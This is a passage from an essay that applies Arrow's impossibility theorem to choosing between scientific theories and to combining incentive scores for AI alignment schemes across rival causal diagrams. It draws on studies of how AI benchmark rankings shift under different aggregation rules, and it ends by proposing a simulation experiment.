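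Seven theories can be made from u, v and w. Seven items have 47,293 possible orderings, counting ties, so an unrestricted domain with two criteria contains more than 2.2 billion combinations. But nine worlds allow only 511 bodies of data. Each determines one ordering by fit, and the ordering by simplicity never changes, so at most 511 combinations can occur. Some orderings by fit are impossible because the theory that allows only u can never fit better than the theory that allows u or v, which includes every world in the first. The same is true of real models, since every straight line is also a parabola with one parameter set to zero.

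Okasha admits that he overlooked this. He raises some doubts about what makes a theory the same theory after a revision, but he largely shares Morreau's view that a theory couldn't have been simpler than it is. He mainly replies that Arrow's proof doesn't require an unrestricted domain, and that many smaller domains also lead to impossibility. Nobody had shown whether impossibility also follows when simplicity is fixed and accuracy can vary freely.

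Weymark settled part of the question by finding a rule that works when neither criterion has ties. With three theories, for example, a rule could always put the simplest first and rank the other two by accuracy. Neither criterion would be a dictator, although few scientists would want to use such a rule. Weymark also proved that any such rule ranks at least one pair in every three theories by one criterion alone. Morreau's objection doesn't affect the Bayesian example, because both priors and likelihoods could have put the theories in a different order.

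### Information that a rule ignores

Rizza (2014), in *Arrow's theorem and theory choice*, agrees with Okasha that Arrow's result comes from a problem with information, but thinks the problem lies in the rule instead of its input. Independence makes the rule treat a ranking of three theories as three unrelated pairs instead of a sequence. Rizza follows the mathematician Donald Saari in letting the order of two theories also depend on how many others lie between them in each ranking. In the cycle of alignment schemes, A is one place above B under two diagrams and two places below it under the other, so they tie. The other pairs tie in the same way, so the result is a three-way tie, as in the Borda count, instead of a cycle.

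Rizza is right that richer input isn't always enough, since Arrow's result still holds for cardinal scores that aren't comparable. But comparable scores do avoid that result, and unlike Rizza's solution, they don't make the order of two schemes depend on which other schemes are being ranked.

*Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice* (2019) argues that the threat to rationality disappears if we take seriously the subjective elements Kuhn described in theory choice. Kuhn thought the criteria were ambiguous as well as hard to weigh. For instance, Copernicus's theory used simpler mathematics than Ptolemy's, but predicting the planets' positions took just as much work. Okasha would split simplicity into two clearer criteria, which adds a voter, since each criterion counts as one. When we choose between causal diagrams, personal judgement about weights doesn't help much unless the scores are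 comparable, because weighted votes can still produce the cycle.

### How diagrams differ from criteria

Simplicity and accuracy are different properties, and a theory has both at once. The incentive strengths that two diagrams give a scheme are rival estimates of the same property, so if they differ, at most one is right. This answers the complaint that comparisons between voters make no sense, but only if the diagrams share an outcome. Comparing one theory's accuracy with another's simplicity is odd, but an incentive of 0.13 clicks under one diagram can sensibly be compared with 0.18 clicks under another.

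The difference also helps with Kuhn's problem of weights. It is hard to see what evidence could show how much scope a gain in simplicity is worth. But a diagram's weight can be the probability that it is correct, and evidence does bear on that. People can still disagree about the probabilities, or about how cautious to be, so this only reduces Kuhn's problem.

Stegenga points out that theory choice has no principled list of criteria to act as voters. Philosophers have proposed many different lists, and splitting a vague criterion adds voters. Splitting a causal hypothesis doesn't cause this problem, because the resulting versions divide its probability among them. But a hypothesis that nobody has thought of gets no weight.

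His doubts about whether enough information is available mostly still apply, since a team may have numbers for some diagrams but not for others. Using the same measure for every diagram also doesn't show that the measure is the right one, because path cutting and the value of control can give different results, just as squares and fourth powers do.

The two cases also differ in that the hypotheses are candidates in theory choice but voters here. A team that picks the most probable diagram and follows its ranking can end up with the worst scheme. Suppose diagrams 1, 2 and 3 have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the evidence has likelihoods of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04 under them. The products are 0.005, 0.012 and 0.008, which give the diagrams probabilities of 20%, 48% and 32%. Diagram 2 is the most probable, and it ranks scheme B first. But if the invented scores share a unit, the expected incentive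 strengths are 3.08 for A, 3.76 for B and 3.28 for C, which makes B the worst scheme. The Bayesian rule is therefore more useful here for weighting the diagrams than for picking one.

Those weights depend on combining the evidence properly, and Stegenga has argued elsewhere that an Arrow-style theorem applies to that task too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply by Eleonora Cresto and Diego Tajer, who argue that evidence bears on hypotheses only together with other assumptions, and that this excludes some of the cases Stegenga's theorem requires.

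### Whether diagrams have fixed rankings

Morreau's point resembles Hurley's objection about moral criteria, which also applies to complete structural causal influence models. If every voter is such a model, only one score table is possible, so unrestricted domain fails entirely.

A bare graph limits how much the ranking of schemes can vary. If scheme A leaves no path through the unwanted variable, its path-cutting score is zero whatever the functions are. No scheme can score lower, so only 6 of the 13 orderings of three schemes, counting ties, are possible.

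Suppose A has this advantage under diagram 1, B under diagram 2 and C under diagram 3. The number of combinations falls from 2,197 to 216, including the original cycle. A rule that always ranks the schemes A, B, C, whatever the diagrams imply, now meets Arrow's conditions other than unrestricted domain. It satisfies weak Pareto because the diagrams can't unanimously favour B over A, C over A or C over B, and it doesn't follow any one diagram. The restriction therefore removes Arrow's impossibility without giving the team a sensible ranking.

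A team also has reasons to want a rule that works for more than one table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one, sensitivity analysis, which checks whether errors in the input would change the result. A team that has estimated its models' functions from data should check how the ranking responds to slightly different estimates.

Fixed rankings can also lead to a different impossibility. A rule is neutral if it treats two pairs of theories alike whenever every criterion orders both pairs the same way. Morreau proves that a neutral rule satisfying weak Pareto must have a dictator if every possible pattern of rankings for three theories occurs somewhere among the cases the rule must handle, even if different patterns involve different theories. Toy Science can meet this condition with twelve theories and 52 bodies of data, even though the order of simplicity never changes.

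The same could happen with a long list of alignment schemes. Ignoring the schemes' names, three diagrams can rank three schemes in 380 different patterns. A list of thirty schemes contains 4,060 groups of three, though not every pattern will necessarily appear. Neutrality is attractive because a team would want to judge all the schemes by the same standard. Adding comparable scores is neutral without creating a dictator, because the sum can rank two pairs differently when the diagrams order them alike but the gaps between their scores differ in size.

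## Experiments on combining scores: evidence from AI benchmarks

No published study appears to test incentive scores across causal influence diagrams. The closest experiments use AI benchmarks, which are sets of tasks used to compare AI models. A leaderboard lists each model's score on each task and combines the scores into one ranking. In Arrow's terms, the models are the alternatives and the tasks are the voters. The scores are real data, and some leaderboards cover dozens of tasks and thousands of models. Researchers can change the rule for combining scores, the units or the list of models and see how this affects the ranking.

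### The rule can change the winner

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022), an early study of this kind, re-ranked the systems on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two benchmarks of language understanding, using several voting rules, and compared the results with the usual average. The same system came first on GLUE under every rule. On SuperGLUE, the Borda count picked the same winner as the average, but three other rules did not, including plurality, which counts only first places.

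Rofin and colleagues also tried the geometric mean, which orders systems the same way as the product rule. It picked the same winners as the ordinary average, but the correlation between the two full rankings was only 0.56 on GLUE and 0.45 on SuperGLUE, where 1 would mean the same order. So in practice, having numerical scores did not determine which rule to use, as the theorems suggest.

Another test started with two random systems and added the others one at a time, counting how often the newcomers changed the ranking. With the Borda count, this happened about eight times on GLUE and five times on SuperGLUE. It never happened with either mean, and couldn't have, because a system's mean doesn't depend on the other systems.

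This advantage led at least one major benchmark to switch to mean scores. HELM, a large suite of tests for language models, first ranked models by mean win rate, which is how often a model beats another on a task. It avoided averaging scores because its tests used different metrics. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that HELM Capabilities adopted mean scores in 2025, partly because win rates depend on which other models are on the list.

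An average is easier to manipulate than mean win rate, though. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, a developer would have to train a model on to put it first. They assumed that training on a subject produces a perfect score in it. The typical model needed 16 subjects under the average and 44.5 under mean win rate. A few very large gains can decide an average because it counts the size of every gap. With incentive scores, an honest mistake is a more likely danger than manipulation, since badly wrong scores under a few diagrams could put a scheme first.

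### Noise acts as a change of unit

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, call a benchmark cardinal if it averages scores and ordinal if it uses only the order of the models on each task. Arrow's theorem applies to ordinal benchmarks. To test cardinal ones, they calculated what would happen if random labels replaced some of the correct answers. If a share α of the answers stays as it was, and a random label gives an expected score of p, then a model's score s becomes

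αs + (1 − α)p.

Suppose two models score 80% and 70% on yes-or-no questions. If half the answers become random, their expected scores are 65% and 60%. The order is the same, but the gap has halved. Zhang and Hardt treat the added randomness as an irrelevant change because it doesn't alter which model is better at the task.

The noise gives each task a new zero and a new unit, changes that Sen's non-comparable cardinal scales allow. The experiment therefore measures how much an average depends on comparable units.

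Zhang and Hardt tested seven cardinal benchmarks, including OpenLLM, a leaderboard for open language models. They searched for the noise levels that would disturb each ranking most. They also measured diversity, which is 0 if all the tasks rank the models alike and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. They give exact results for three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Pairs of models that swap | Largest move, as a share of the ranking |
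|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

On OpenLLM, a well-chosen mixture of noise reverses the order of more than half of all pairs of models and moves one model about 85 places in the ranking. Diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of pairs that swap and 0.77 with the largest change in rank. Zhang and Hardt conclude that a benchmark can be diverse or stable but not both.

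To test eleven ordinal benchmarks, they instead ranked the top fifth of the models and then added weaker ones. On more than half of these benchmarks, at least one model moved by at least half the length of the ranking. The correlations with diversity were weaker, at 0.61 and 0.50.

With cardinal scores, therefore, adding a model no longer changes the ranking of the other models, but changing the unit in which a task is scored does.

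The test behind the table's figures is severe, because it searches for the most damaging noise and lets one task's unit shrink to a hundredth of another's or less. A milder version, which corresponds to Sen's partial comparability, keeps at least half of every task's answers correct. No task's weight can then be more than twice another's, so k is 2. Zhang and Hardt still found noise levels that reversed 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM and moved one model through 45% of the ranking. A team that knew the tasks' units only within a factor of 2 would have to leave at least 13% of the pairs unranked, and possibly more, because other noise levels may reverse other pairs.

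OpenLLM may also be an unusually hard case. Zhang and Hardt used only its top 100 models out of thousands. A model weak on one task gets into that group only if it is strong on others, so selecting the models with the best averages can make tasks seem more opposed than they are. A shortlist of alignment schemes could have the same problem if a team has already discarded the schemes that do badly under every diagram.

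It is also debatable whether the noise is irrelevant. Someone who knew that half of a task's answers were random could double the gaps between models before averaging, just as a team would convert tenths of a click into clicks. The ranking is unstable only if nobody knows the noise levels or corrects for them. So the experiment shows that mistakes about units can matter a great deal, but not that the units cannot be compared.

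Zhang and Hardt's formula also suggests a remedy they don't test. If we subtract the chance score of 50%, the two models score 30 and 20 without noise and 15 and 10 with it. The ratio is 1.5 in both cases, so scores above chance behave like a ratio scale. Multiplying them across tasks would give the same ranking at any noise level, as long as every model beats chance on every task.

### Scales that depend on the models

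Many benchmarks can't average raw scores because their tasks use different metrics. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data-science competitions, rescales the scores in each setting so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. This is the range normalisation used in relative utilitarianism, and it means that adding a very weak model can change how the others rank.

Fixed reference scores avoid this until somebody updates them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a scale on which a lower reference score becomes 0 and an upper one becomes 1. The developers raised the upper reference as stronger models appeared, and they note that combined scores are directly comparable only if they use the same references. In an invented example, model P scores 40 and 20 on two tasks, and model Q scores 25 and 33. With references of 0 and 50 on both tasks, P averages 0.60 and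 Q averages 0.58. If the upper reference on the first task rises to 80, P's average falls to 0.45 and Q's to 0.49, so Q overtakes P although neither model's task scores have changed.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) points out that random guessing can supply a lower reference point for benchmark scores, but that a suitable upper one is harder to find. Incentive scores have the same problem because they have no natural maximum.

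*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these decisions can matter together. It scored six small Norwegian language models that differed only in their training data. Two evaluation methods gave rankings with a correlation of −0.6, meaning that they disagreed on the order of 12 of the 15 pairs of models. The training data that ranked first under one method ranked last under the other. But the methods differed in five respects, including how they posed the questions, so the result doesn't show how much of the reversal came from rescaling.

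Other rankings are much more stable. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models that analyse data from wearable devices, reports that the best model and the top three stayed the same under every combination of reference model and score limits tested. Replacing one accuracy metric with another changed some combined scores by up to 8.45 points but did not change the top three.

One explanation for such stability is that many tasks measure much the same ability. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of tests for AI agents, finds that a single underlying dimension explains 67.1% of the variation in scores on whole benchmarks, but only 32.0% of the variation in scores on individual tasks. Averaging within a benchmark hides much of the disagreement between tasks, although some of that disagreement may be noise. For alignment schemes, this suggests checking how strongly the diagrams disagree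 before worrying about exact units.

### Restricting the rankings instead

Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to keep the rankings and check whether troublesome combinations of them ever occur. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) did this with HELM's results for 22 language models on MMLU. The voters are metrics such as accuracy, speed and output length, and each MMLU subject is a separate election.

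Cycles occur in these data. On questions about formal logic, accuracy ranks the models GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, from best to worst. Speed ranks them Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and brevity ranks them GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5. These rankings form the same cycle as schemes A, B and C. The researchers searched through sets of three metrics and found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

They then tested three conditions that rule out cycles. Black's condition requires that the models can be arranged along a single dimension so that each metric has one peak. Group separability requires that every set of three or more models can be split into two groups, with each metric ranking all of one group above all of the other. Which group ranks higher can differ between metrics. Both conditions guarantee an ordering only if the number of metrics is odd. The third and strictest condition requires that any two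 metrics rank at most one pair of models differently.

The study covered 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. At least one condition held on all 57 subjects in 46.5% of these combinations. Black's condition held on all subjects in 40.9%, group separability in 34.7% and the strictest condition in 13.2%. The results depended heavily on which metrics were used as voters, as the figures for sets of three metrics show.

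| Metrics | Cases that meet Black's condition | Cases in which majority comparison gives an ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

These figures are less encouraging than they look. The accuracy metrics differ only in how closely a model's answer must match the correct one, so they nearly always agree. In a vote among two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric, the accuracy metrics form a majority, and the result is mostly a ranking by accuracy. The equivalent with causal diagrams would be listing one hypothesis twice so that it outvotes a rival.

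Many of the comparisons also involved only three models, where even random rankings often meet Black's condition. With three models and three metrics, 92.6% of comparisons in the real data met it, compared with 77.8% for random rankings. With nine models, the shares were 22.6% and almost zero. The real data therefore met the condition more often than chance would predict, but much less often when there were more models.

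The conditions were rarer still in OpenML, a collection of results for machine-learning algorithms. With one metric for accuracy and two for computing time, none of the 80 datasets met Black's condition and only four were group-separable. But majority comparison can produce an ordering even when neither condition holds, and it produced one on 40 datasets. On another 21, one algorithm beat all the others even though the full ranking contained a cycle or a tie.

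In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues recommend testing for the conditions, then for an ordering, then for a single winner. If all three tests fail, they suggest a shortlist, the smallest group in which every member beats everything outside it. A shortlist wouldn't help with the invented score table, because it would contain all three schemes.

For alignment schemes, this approach also depends on how much the diagrams agree. They might agree as closely as the accuracy metrics do, but a team usually lists several diagrams because the diagrams differ on important paths. Even without a cycle, majority comparison would prefer a scheme with incentive strengths of (1, 1, 50) to one with (2, 2, 2) because the first is lower in two of the three diagrams, and few safety teams would accept that choice.

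### What benchmark scores leave open

The same percentage can mean different things on different benchmarks. A rise from 50% to 55% on yes-or-no questions is a first step above guessing, but the same rise on free-answer questions starts far above guessing, which scores close to zero. Rescaling scores so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1 makes the first rise 0.10 and the second about 0.05. The tasks can still differ in difficulty, and Zhang and Hardt note that progress on easy tasks raises an average more than equally impressive progress on hard ones.

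No evidence could show how many points on a law task are worth one point on a mathematics task. In this respect, benchmark tasks are more like Kuhn's criteria than like rival causal diagrams. Benchmarks may therefore make the weights seem more arbitrary than they would be for diagrams that share an outcome.

Benchmarks also have no correct overall ranking to compare with the combined one, so most of these studies measure stability instead. A stable ranking can still be wrong or uninformative. One artificial benchmark in Zhang and Hardt's study is the most stable of all because it repeats a single task 100 times, but it contains no more information than that task.

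### A direct test

Simulating causal diagrams could supply the correct answer that benchmarks lack. An experimenter could build a small simulated recommender whose optimal policy can be calculated exactly, as in the CliffWorld experiments on goal-directedness. About six diagrams would describe different ways posts might affect opinions and clicks. About five schemes would remove information links or causal paths but leave the reward at one point per click, so all the scores share a unit. The experimenter would calculate each score by path cutting, always with the same protected variable, and repeat this for many randomly chosen sets of functions.

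In each trial, one diagram would be true, with a probability equal to its credence, and every aggregation rule would choose a scheme without knowing which one. The loss would be the chosen scheme's incentive strength under the true diagram minus the lowest strength of any scheme under that diagram. In the invented table, A's losses under the three diagrams are 0, 3 and 1, and B's are 1, 0 and 7. If the diagrams are equally probable, the average loss is 1.33 for A and 2.67 for B, so a team that chose B because it had measured diagram 2 in tenths of a unit would double its expected loss.

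The weighted sum has the lowest expected loss by definition when the units and credences are correct, so testing only that case would prove nothing. The experimenter should multiply each diagram's scores by an unknown factor, gradually raise the limit on the factor's size, and find the point at which majority comparison, the product or the worst-case rule does better than the sum. Other trials could use wrong credences, leave out the true diagram, list one diagram twice or add a scheme that is worse than another under every diagram.

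A separate experiment would have to measure how large the errors about units are. Several teams could each receive a description of the same recommender in different variables and estimate what each variable is worth in clicks. Comparing their estimates with the true values would show whether teams can realistically know units to within a factor of 2.

The experimenter should also train agents under each scheme instead of relying only on calculated optimal behaviour. If agents with lower incentive scores changed users' opinions as often as agents with higher scores, the scores would be a poor guide to safety however they were combined. If the scores did predict behaviour, the experimenter would still need to check whether the teams' errors about units were small enough for the sum to beat majority comparison. The result would depend on the experimenter's diagrams and functions, so other researchers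 should repeat the test with their own.
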